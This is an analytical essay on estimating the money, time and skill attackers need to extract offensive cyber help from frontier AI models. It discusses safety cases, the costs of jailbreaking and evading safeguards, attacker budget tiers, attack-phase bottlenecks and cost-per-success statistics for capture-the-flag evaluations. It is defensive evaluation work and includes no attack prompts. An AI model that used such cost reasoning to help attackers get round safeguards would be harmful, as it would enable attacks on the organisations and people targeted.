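# Estimating what it costs to draw offensive capabilities out of frontier AI models

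## What is being estimated, and why a safety case needs it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day. The skills that let it repair software or explain chemistry could also help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, so its developer has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. That decision is partly economic, because few attackers will bother if getting useful help from the model takes more money and effort than the help is worth to them, but many will if it takes only a monthly subscription and an afternoon. The quantity to estimate is the money, time and expertise an attacker needs to reach a harmful result with the model's help.

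Under company policy, a release can already depend on judgements of this sort, at least on paper. Large developers publish safety frameworks that set out the protections they will add once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these frameworks commonly require a capability test before the protections are added, and a residual risk analysis or a safety case afterwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework under which an internal safety group can find the protections too weak and recommend stronger ones or a different kind of deployment.

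### The safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The argument can be pictured as a tree with an objective at the top. In the paper's example, the objective is to keep the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The claims below the objective imply it if they are all true. The developer splits each claim into narrower ones until evidence can support them directly, such as test results, expert judgements or records of procedure. The case also states its scope, meaning who can use the model, with which protections, and for how long the argument holds.

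A reviewer can challenge such a tree by arguing that the lower claims do not establish the upper one, or that the evidence does not support the lowest claims. The burden of proof is on the developer, because reviewers presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them.

Safety cases come from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that following design rules did not push companies to assess safety as a whole. Despite the long use of safety cases, Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence on whether they work. They also report that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, while some critics think they create false assurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes rebuilding AI safety cases on methods from the older industries.

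In a safety case, a cost figure is always evidence near the bottom of the argument tree, and the developer still has to supply the claims that connect it with harm. If testers needed 80 hours to draw out a capability, for example, the developer would need separate support for the claim that hardly anyone will use the model to attack a hospital.

### Arguing that the model cannot do it

The simplest case for release is an inability argument, which holds that the model cannot do the dangerous thing even without protections. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed one for cyberattacks. It starts with a risk model, then moves to a proxy task, an evaluation setting and finally a result.

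A risk model consists of an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with no security training, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The method is finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as a power or water supplier. The developer has to show that the AI model cannot raise this person's ability to the next tier, that of an apprentice with one to three years of professional security experience. Goemans and colleagues start from the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI model too weak for basic attacks is unlikely to enable harder ones. That inference seems a little shaky, because an expert can sometimes use a partly correct answer that would leave a beginner stuck.

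Developers can't test a model on a live power station, so they use a proxy task. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set tests finding vulnerabilities and another tests exploiting them. Each set needs a pass mark, and evaluators can't set a meaningful one unless they know how non-experts and apprentices would score with only an internet search. Goemans and colleagues would like to measure this with experiments and to draw on expert opinion as well. They also note that a company that wants to release a model has reason to pick tasks the model performs badly on.

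Evaluators also choose the setting. The model can work alone inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. It can also work with some guidance from a person, or volunteers can attempt the task by chatting with it. The choice matters because an attacker with some programming skill may get further by building an automated agent than by typing questions.

The result, a score below the pass mark, proves little on its own, because a model can also fail when the testers have not tried very hard. So the template adds a claim that the testers did not fall short of what the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably achieve. Goemans and colleagues call such a shortfall "prosaic underelicitation". How hard the testers have to work therefore depends on the attacker. A modest effort may be enough to match the analyst with $1,000, but not a state agency.

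This chain contains an implicit cost estimate, though no price appears in it. The attacker has a budget, the testers failed after a certain amount of effort, and the developer infers that success would cost the attacker more than the budget allows. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative standard of acceptable risk because they think numbers would make the field look more rigorous than it is.

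Some evaluators now state that inference as a figure. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) prices jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a protected model to answer requests it should refuse. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of misuse. Where the search found no universal jailbreak, the entry reads "more than" a given sum. An attacker using the same method would probably have to spend at least that much, and possibly no amount would be enough.

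Two cautions apply to any figure of this kind. The first is that spending a given sum without a success does not show that a success costs that much on average. Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts at $20 each and all of them fail. A model with a true success rate of 3% would still fail 100 times in a row about one time in twenty, and at that rate a success costs $667 on average. At the usual 95% confidence, the $2,000 spent therefore supports only the claim that a success costs more than about $670 on average.

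The other caution is that the bound applies only to the search method that produced it. In the *Leaderboard* tests, expert-guided searches found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search on both of the models that proved susceptible. A poor search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled attacker would find.

### Arguing that the safeguards hold

Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to work for early safety cases but then stop working, because improving models would eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. This soon began to happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

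A developer in that position needs a safeguards argument, which is that the model could help with the dangerous task but safeguards keep the risk low. These safeguards are measures against misuse, such as training the model to refuse, classifiers that block requests or answers, monitoring, and account bans. The cost estimate matters far more in this argument, because it measures how hard the safeguards are to evade. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a full safety case around the time that a red team, hired by the developer to attack the system, spends evading safeguards.

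Testers who fail at an inability test give a lower bound on the effort needed with their method, while testers who break a safeguard after 80 hours give an upper bound, because someone else may do it in eight. A safety case needs the lower bound because it must account for the easiest route an attacker might find. Developers try to close the gap by giving their testers advantages. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosening them, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. If people with those advantages still need weeks, an outsider probably needs longer. The same document says that red teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

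### Two jobs called elicitation

People in the field use "elicitation" for two different jobs, and a cost figure for one of them can pass for the other.

The first is the developer's. Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. For a safety test, the developer does this on the unguarded model, the version with its safeguards removed or switched off, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

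The second job belongs to the attacker, who has to get past the released model's safeguards and then get good work out of the model with whatever prompts and scaffold they can manage. Their cost is roughly the cost of a run on the unguarded model plus the cost of evading the safeguards.

Confusing the two can lead to an estimate that is too high or too low. A developer who tests the released model, sees it refuse and concludes that it lacks the ability has mistaken the effect of the safeguards for inability. An analyst who treats the computing bill for a run on the unguarded model as the price of an attack has left out the cost of getting past the safeguards. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run and alter a copy, so most of that extra cost disappears and the two figures become similar.

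An inability argument assumes that the attacker has the harder job, so if the developer can't draw out a capability from the unguarded model, an attacker shouldn't be able to draw it out of the released one. This holds only while the developer is at least as good at elicitation as the attacker, and the attacker has some advantages. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state may be able to train a model on private collections of vulnerabilities that the evaluators lack. Attackers can also use better scaffolds that appear in the months after release. The sample safety case in Buhl and colleagues allows for this with a margin that covers a year of expected gains from scaffolds and prompting, as well as some further training. Once models exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

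### The four parts of the cost

The attacker's cost has four parts:

*C = S + n·c + h·w + q·L*

The first part, *S*, is the setup cost, which covers tools, access to the model, and a jailbreak if the attacker needs one. The second is the number of attempts *n* times the cost per attempt *c*, which is mostly the charge for computation. The third is the hours of human labour *h* times the wage *w*, and the last is the chance *q* of being caught times the resulting loss *L*. Time spent finding a jailbreak can be counted under setup or labour, but not both.

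The cost estimate has no separate term for expertise, which appears instead as a higher wage when the attacker hires a specialist, or as more hours when a beginner works alone. This assumes that time and money are exchangeable, but a student with three free months and no savings cannot hire a specialist. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* and call it simplistic.

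Counts of attempts and hours have to include failed attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a worked estimate for attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Half of the attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and perhaps succeed. The average attempt takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 days. If every ten-day attempt succeeds, there is one success for every four attempts, so each success requires an average of 4 × 4.25 = 17 days of labour, ten on the successful attack and seven on failed ones.

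The fourth part comes from the economics of crime. Hui and Zhou (2020), in *The Economics of Hacking*, apply Gary Becker's 1968 model, in which a hacker attacks when

*(1 − q)·U₁ + q·U₂ > U₀*

*U₁* is the value of the crime, after direct costs, to a hacker who gets away with it, *U₂* is its value to one who is caught, and *U₀* is the value of staying out of crime. The condition can be rearranged as *U₁ − q·(U₁ − U₂) > U₀*, where *q·(U₁ − U₂)* is the expected loss from being caught. *U₀* accounts for the wage, which is what the hacker could have earned elsewhere. The expected loss is probably small for much cybercrime. Hui and Zhou cite an FBI official's estimate that victims reported only about 10% of security incidents. Red teams cannot measure this loss because they do not risk arrest.

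Unlike the other three parts of the cost, setup can be shared among attackers. In an invented example, a jailbreak costs $20,000 to find, and an attack using it takes 20 attempts at $50 each and 40 hours of work at $50 an hour, with a 1% chance of losing $100,000. An attacker working alone faces an expected cost of $24,000. If 200 attackers split the cost of the jailbreak, each pays $100 for it and the expected total falls to $4,100 each. If someone posts the jailbreak on a forum for free, setup takes only the time to find the post. Clymer and colleagues warn that people with no harmful plans of their own may find and share jailbreaks, which sharply raises the risk from others. What a red team spends to find a jailbreak is therefore a much better estimate of the first attacker's setup cost than of later attackers'.

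The same arithmetic applies to one attacker with many victims. Carlini and colleagues use a simple model in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the upfront cost of finding a weakness and turning it into a working attack. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one on a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less. So criminals have mostly left small programs alone, but an AI model that cuts the upfront cost could make them worth attacking.

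Whether these sums deter an attacker depends on what the attack brings in. According to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), an attacker goes ahead only if the chance of success times the value of the prize exceeds the cost. If the invented attack above has expected takings of $10,000, it is worth attempting at $4,100 but not at $24,000. The cost without the model also matters. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes judging models by how much they lower the cost of each stage of an attack. By that measure, $4,100 is no cause for alarm if the attacker could already do the job for $3,000 without the model.

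Not every attacker weighs cost against profit, though. Hui and Zhou cite a 2002 survey of more than 200 hackers in which only 4% gave money as their main motive. The survey is old and ransomware has since become an industry, but someone who wants revenge or mass casualties has no revenue to weigh against the cost. Cost stops such an attacker only if they can't afford it, so an estimate is useful only once the developer has specified who the attacker is and how much money they have.

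## Choosing the attacker, the attack and the baseline

The developer has to choose an attacker, because budgets differ. An attack that costs $24,000 is out of reach for a hobbyist with $1,000, would take most of the savings of someone with $30,000, and is a small expense for a criminal group with $1 million. The developer also has to choose the attack, since a model may save a lot of work on one kind and none on another. Finally, it has to choose the baseline, which is what the attacker could do without the model and at what cost.

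### Attackers by money, skill and time

The weakest attacker in the range is a novice working alone, whom Clymer and colleagues give little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, which excludes people who ask one alarming question and give up. This threshold affects how useful a safeguard is, because three extra days of work would deter many dabblers but probably few people who were already prepared to spend a month.

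A scale from RAND, a US research organisation, covers more capable attackers. It dates from 2024 and sorts hacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), each with a maximum budget for a single operation. RAND reproduced the definitions in a 2026 report.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security experience | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
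| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or inside access | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, including legal cover | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
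| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND developed the OC levels with experts to help AI companies protect model weights from theft. Each level includes everything the levels below it can do, so money, skill and time rise together. This is useful for planning a defence but fits misuse badly. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case may have nearly three times the budget of an OC2 professional and less skill than an OC1 amateur. The data analyst in Goemans and colleagues' template has OC1 money and OC2 time. If a developer's safety case specifies only "OC1", it is unclear whether it covers either of these people, so it seems better to state money, skill and time separately.

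Attackers also differ in how much they fear detection. The safeguards in Clymer and colleagues' example include identity checks, account bans and reports to the police, which matter a lot to a novice with one identity and a clean record. RAND lists legal cover among the resources of an OC4 team, so its members have little reason to fear arrest, but a spying operation can lose its value once the victim notices it. Such a team might avoid a model whose developer monitors its use, even if getting past the refusals were easy.

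Money hardly constrains a state. RAND cites a claim that North Korea puts $400 million to $800 million into cyber operations, and cautions against pricing a state's attack at the full cost of building it. A web browser exploit might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has the tools and staff pays much less for each further use. For such an attacker, the better question is whether the model lets it do something new, or much more of what it already does.

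Company policies concentrate on the lower end of the scale. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, finds that its members' cyber thresholds mostly concern help that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. Amazon's threshold names a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. One of Meta's names no attacker and describes an outcome, the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network.

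The frameworks generally leave out skilled, well-funded groups, though these could do the most harm. The Forum suggests that such groups may get less immediate value from the models. That was a fair guess when models worked at a beginner's level, but it becomes less plausible as they take on expert work. The Forum also leaves open how to weigh a little help for thousands of novices against a lot of help for one group.

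### Finding the expensive parts of an attack

Once a developer has chosen an attacker, the Forum advises it to write out the steps of the attack, list the tools and skills each step requires, and look for the steps where attackers get stuck, since help with a step that was already easy saves them little.

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* divides an attack into seven phases, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares the malicious code (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery), uses a weakness to run it (exploitation) and sets up lasting access (installation). The attacker then controls the captured machines from outside (command and control) and carries out the attack's goal, such as stealing files (actions on objectives).

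The method starts with a set of typical attacks, which the researchers compare to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. If the basket stays representative, changes in its price show what AI is doing to attackers' costs. To fill it, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of other incidents. They favoured attacks that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, and chose seven types:

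- phishing, which tricks people into handing over access
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a service until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's link to its database
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in web pages that other people open
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about

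The recorded attempts seem to come largely from known hacking groups in more than 20 countries that used Google's model, Gemini. The record covers only what Google could see, so it leaves out any use of a downloaded model on a private machine.

The researchers next looked for bottlenecks, the phases that take up a large part of the attacker's effort. They studied incident records and asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the cost of two past attacks each, from a set of thirteen that included Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. For each phase, the experts estimated how many days a median-skilled Google specialist would need to repeat it without AI, and how much equipment and other expenses would cost. A second expert checked or separately estimated every case. The researchers converted days to dollars using a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if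 it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
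| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The $525,000 comes almost entirely from one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Without it, the average for that phase drops to $16,500. There are only thirteen attacks, with one or two initial estimates for each, so I would be wary of every dollar amount here, though weaponization's lead over the other phases looks fairly solid.

The shares limit how much a model can save. If phase *i* makes up a share *sᵢ* of the total cost, and a model cuts the cost of that phase by a fraction *rᵢ*, the attacker saves

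*Σ sᵢ·rᵢ*

of the total. On the average shares, a model that did all the weaponization for free would save 36%. Cutting both weaponization and reconnaissance by 90% would save 0.9 × (0.359 + 0.192), or about half. The researchers' main worry is a collapse in the cost of attacks, and on these figures a collapse would take large savings in most phases at once.

That calculation applies to a Google specialist, who can do every phase of the attack. A novice who can't write working malware at any price is stuck at weaponization, so a model that removes this one obstacle makes the whole attack possible. The dollar figures also depend on the attacker, because the same days of work cost a tenth as much where a specialist earns $50,000.

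The researchers then matched tests to the bottlenecks. They took 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a testing company, which lowered the risk that the answers were in the model's training data. The challenges cover finding and exploiting weaknesses, avoiding detection, and attacking simulated networks. The method's final stage is to run the tests and score how far the model lowers costs, using measures such as its speed compared with a person's. The published results don't include that score. They give success rates and a map of possible savings by phase, with no amounts of money.

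An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It could run up to 30 commands per challenge. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and 30% on developing malware, but only 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made simple syntax errors or kept retrying small variations of a failed idea. The researchers judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities.

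That score is from early 2025 and is now out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a later model that crossed an early-warning threshold for cyber uplift, but not the full threshold, in tests that included eight challenges based on the same research. The *Model Card* for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents, reports a similar outcome for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

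Models have also improved on other tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that in 2025 models began to complete cyber tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Anthropic's Mythos completed every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, and that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The survey of human costs is less dated than the Gemini score because it doesn't depend on any model.

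### What the attacker would do otherwise

Google DeepMind's experts estimated the cost of attacks without any AI, but an attacker today can also use models that are already available. Amazon's threshold allows for this by counting only help beyond what public research and tools provide. The relevant baseline for an attacker is the outside option, the cheapest other way to do the same work.

Suppose running a task on a new model costs *R*, getting past the model's safeguards costs another *E*, and doing the task by the cheapest alternative costs *A*. An attacker who compares prices pays the smaller of *R + E* and *A*. The safeguards therefore add the smaller of *E* and *A − R* to the attacker's cost, or nothing if *A* is less than *R*.

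Suppose a run of a new model costs $85 and evading its safeguards costs $20,000, but a downloadable model does the same job for $46. The attacker will use the downloadable model and avoid the $20,000. If the only alternative is a specialist who charges $30,000, the safeguards add the full $20,000 to the attacker's costs, but using the new model still saves almost $10,000.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, largely determine which of these cases applies. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. It estimated that the open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

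The shorter lag was measured on 70 narrow tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

The longer lag comes from cyber ranges, including a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months earlier. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. The ranges also lack active defenders.

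AISI's prices are for runs of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). The last column covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Model | Weights | 100-million-token run | Cost per task solved by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | About $85 | $15.17 |
| First | GLM-5.2 | Open | About $46 | $6.12 |
| Second | Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | About $85 | $12.50 |
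| Second | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | $0.28 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual bills may differ. The $1.19 run is also not directly comparable, because V4-Pro did not get as far on the range as Opus 4.5. An OC1 amateur with $1,000 could still afford eleven runs on the most expensive model in the table. Computing charges at this level exclude nobody, although the expected cost per success also depends on how many runs fail.

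In a safety case, a frontier developer might count on its safeguards adding cost only for the four to seven months by which open models lag. After that, an open model may do similar work with little to stop misuse, since AISI found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of open models. The true lag may be slightly shorter than measured, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. The lag could also widen if open models don't match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether they will.

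When available models are the only baseline, a release passes if it adds little to what attackers already have. Ten releases in a row can pass this test and together cut attackers' costs a great deal. A developer can guard against this by also reporting how much each model helps attackers compared with having no AI at all.

The strongest attackers could also steal the weights and run the model without its safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a new security standard for misuse risks that builds on RAND's second level, which should stop most OC2 attackers, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The standard does not cover state teams. If a state team can steal the weights for less than it would spend on evading the safeguards, the cost of theft is the relevant figure.

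### Whether attackers would use it

Attackers may not carry out an attack even if they can afford it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that this makes capability tests weak evidence of risk. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and estimates the damage. A capability test identifies the hazard but supplies only part of the evidence on frequency.

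To judge frequency, they would also ask whether the model cuts attackers' costs, lets them attack many more targets, is easy to use and helps them avoid defences. To judge damage, they would ask who is likely to adopt it, and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and brings in new attackers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails cheaply and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. An industry group that counts attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. Perhaps writing the emails was never the expensive part. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite an argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, to find the most gullible victims,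 in which case tests of fluency measure the wrong skill. They accept that slow adoption could also explain the numbers.

They then tested three models from 2023 and 2024 as assistants to an attacker, using 100 realistic technical questions. The models answered at least 90% of them, and the answers were correct between 33% and 55% of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, because the help sped up known techniques without greatly cutting costs or letting complete novices carry out an attack.

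Google DeepMind's attack-chain method answers part of this objection. It starts from recorded attempts by real attackers, which gives some evidence of adoption, and it compares the model with what people can do at a known cost. Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask for both. But a record that a group asked Gemini for help doesn't establish that the help was useful, and the method doesn't estimate how many more attacks would follow from a given fall in cost. It uses severity to help decide which attacks to include but doesn't convert it into expected damage.

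The phishing case also shows that a bottleneck analysis can miss an important factor. Google DeepMind's list for phishing has three items: researching the target, creating the malicious file or link, and getting it to the victim. A supply of free web addresses could fall under the third, but a tester using the list would have had no reason to expect that closing one registration service would matter more than a new language model.

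Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge an argument for testing capabilities broadly: nobody can reliably predict which ones will become dangerous, so broad testing gives early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and need some way to set priorities. Estimating damage directly is also difficult. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls its harm estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios "highly uncertain" because of a lack of historical and empirical data, and uses them mainly to set priorities.

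The moderate rating came from testing an older generation of models. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that they might become concerned if an open-weight model without safety training answered their questions much more accurately. AISI used different tasks, so its results don't settle whether that has happened. But an open model that performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on expert-level work is much closer to that condition than any model Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested.

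## What a successful attack run costs

In AISI's comparison, one run of Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85, whether or not it succeeds. An attacker needs to know the cost of getting a successful run, which depends on how often the model fails and how much each failure costs. Most published evaluations report only the first of these, as a success rate (the share of runs in which the model completed the task).

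*When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, argues that a low success rate doesn't show that a model lacks a skill, as a low exam mark might for a person. A model can have a skill and show it only occasionally, and an attacker can often run it again. If one run in 100 works, each success costs about $100 when a run costs $1, and about $10,000 when a run costs $100.

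The measure Irregular proposes is the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. With an average cost per run of *c* and a success rate of *p*,

*expected cost per success = c / p*

This replaces *n·c* in the four-part formula for the attacker's cost, because an attacker needs *1/p* attempts on average. It excludes setup, labour and the risk of arrest.

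### Two of Irregular's challenges

Irregular gives results for an unnamed leading model on two of its own challenges. In one, the model has to exploit a program that uses a cryptographic scheme incorrectly. In the other, it has to move between machines in a network and exploit a publicly known software flaw.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
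|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The expected cost per success is $40.18 / 0.0416, or about $966, for the network challenge and $3.81 / 0.017, or about $224, for the other challenge. The network challenge has the higher success rate but costs about four times as much per success, so ranking the two by success rate would put them in the wrong order for an attacker on a budget.

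A successful run costs less than an average one because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing run continues to the limit. The price of an attack is the average cost of all runs divided by the success rate. On the network challenge, using the $7.15 cost of a successful run instead would underestimate the price by a factor of 135. The mistake is easy to make because some developers publish an average for successful runs. Irregular notes that the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives one for the CyberGym benchmark, along with the average for all runs.

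Failed runs accounted for about $958 of the $965. Irregular let each network run continue for up to 1,000 steps, compared with 100 for cryptography, and an attacker might spend less by giving up sooner. Assuming every successful run would still finish before it cost $15, an attacker who abandoned runs at that point would pay for 23 failures at $15 each and one success at $7, or about $350 in total. Stopping early would save little on the cryptography challenge, since successful runs cost nearly as much as failed ones.

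The expected cost per success depends on where the tester sets the limit for a run, which may not be the best limit for an attacker. Irregular criticises fixed step limits because the results then reflect an arbitrary cutoff as well as the model's ability, and suggests basing the cutoff on what the relevant attacker could afford.

Cost per success can also be used to compare a strong, expensive model with a weak, cheap one. AISI gives a cost of $1.19 for a long run of DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a 1% success rate would mean $119 per success. A model that costs $85 a run would need to succeed about 71% of the time to match that. The model and settings that are cheapest per success may not be the ones a developer tests before a release.

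### The average and the budget

An attacker who sets aside exactly $224 for the cryptography challenge may still come away with nothing. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* at 1.7%, the expected cost of $224 covers about 59 runs, which give an attacker a 64% chance of success. Half of all attackers would succeed within 41 runs, for about $156. A 95% chance takes about 175 runs and costs about $670, three times the expected cost.

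This matters when a developer compares a cost with an attacker's budget. RAND's weakest attacker, an amateur with $1,000, could afford 262 runs at the cryptography challenge and would almost certainly succeed. The same $1,000 buys only 24 runs at the network challenge, which give a 64% chance of success, so more than a third of such amateurs would run out of money first. A 95% chance would take about $2,850. Irregular says that evaluators should treat challenges like these as practically solved. That is hard to dispute for the cryptography challenge. For the network challenge, the claim holds if the attacker is a professional with $10,000, but the amateur's success is likely but far from certain.

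The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that the model breaks half of the targets in 3.4% of runs and never breaks the other half, so that the average is still 1.7%. An attacker who spreads runs over many targets still pays $224 per success, but for an attacker who wants one particular target, there is a 50% chance that the model will never break it, however much the attacker spends.

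### How far to trust a handful of successes

Irregular doesn't give the number of runs behind the 1.7% success rate. If it came from one success in 60, the standard exact method gives a 95% interval for the true rate of 0.04% to 8.9%. The expected cost per success, estimated at $224, could then be anywhere from about $43 to about $9,000.

A developer who wants to argue that an attack is too expensive has to use the bottom of the range, and can't rely on $224 if the evidence is also compatible with $43. More runs would narrow the range. Ten successes in 600 runs would give the same success rate but shrink the range to roughly $125 to $475. The 600 runs would cost about $2,300 instead of $230, which is not much for a company deciding whether to release a frontier model. For the network challenge, 600 runs would cost about $24,000.

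Testers don't have to repeat every task 600 times, because some estimates settle quickly. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which continues an evaluation where the uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Tasks with one or two successes are the ones worth paying to run more times.

### Tasks the model never solves

When a model never succeeds, the formula would have testers divide by zero. They can still work out a lower bound. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all fail is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with the result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

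*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05*, which is about −3. For small *p*, *ln(1 − p)* is close to −*p*, so *p* is about *3/n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The expected cost per success is then at least

*c / (3/n) = n·c / 3*

The testers spent *n·c* in total, so a success costs at least about a third of that. This gives the $670 in the earlier example of 100 failures at $20 each. With only a few runs the exact bound is higher, so a third is a conservative estimate.

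Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, and contrasts a task still unsolved after $10,000 with one that testers dropped after $2. $10,000 of failures spread over many runs supports the claim that a success costs more than $3,300, while $2 of failures only supports the claim that it costs more than 67 cents.

Testers therefore have to spend three times an attacker's whole budget without a success to show that the expected cost is above that budget. This is a weak claim, because an attacker whose budget equals the expected cost succeeds more often than not. To claim that the attacker has less than a 5% chance, the developer needs testers to spend nearly 60 times the attacker's budget without a success. For the amateur with $1,000, that is almost $60,000 on a single task, which a large company could manage. For a criminal group with $1 million, it is almost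 $60 million, so nobody is going to establish by repetition alone that such a group would fail.

A model that fails a task in all 100 runs may still be able to do it, because that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%. One success in 100 proves that the model can do the task, but is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. Because these ranges overlap, they give limited support to Irregular's view that a task with no successes is a likely limit of the model's ability, and so different in kind from a task with a few.

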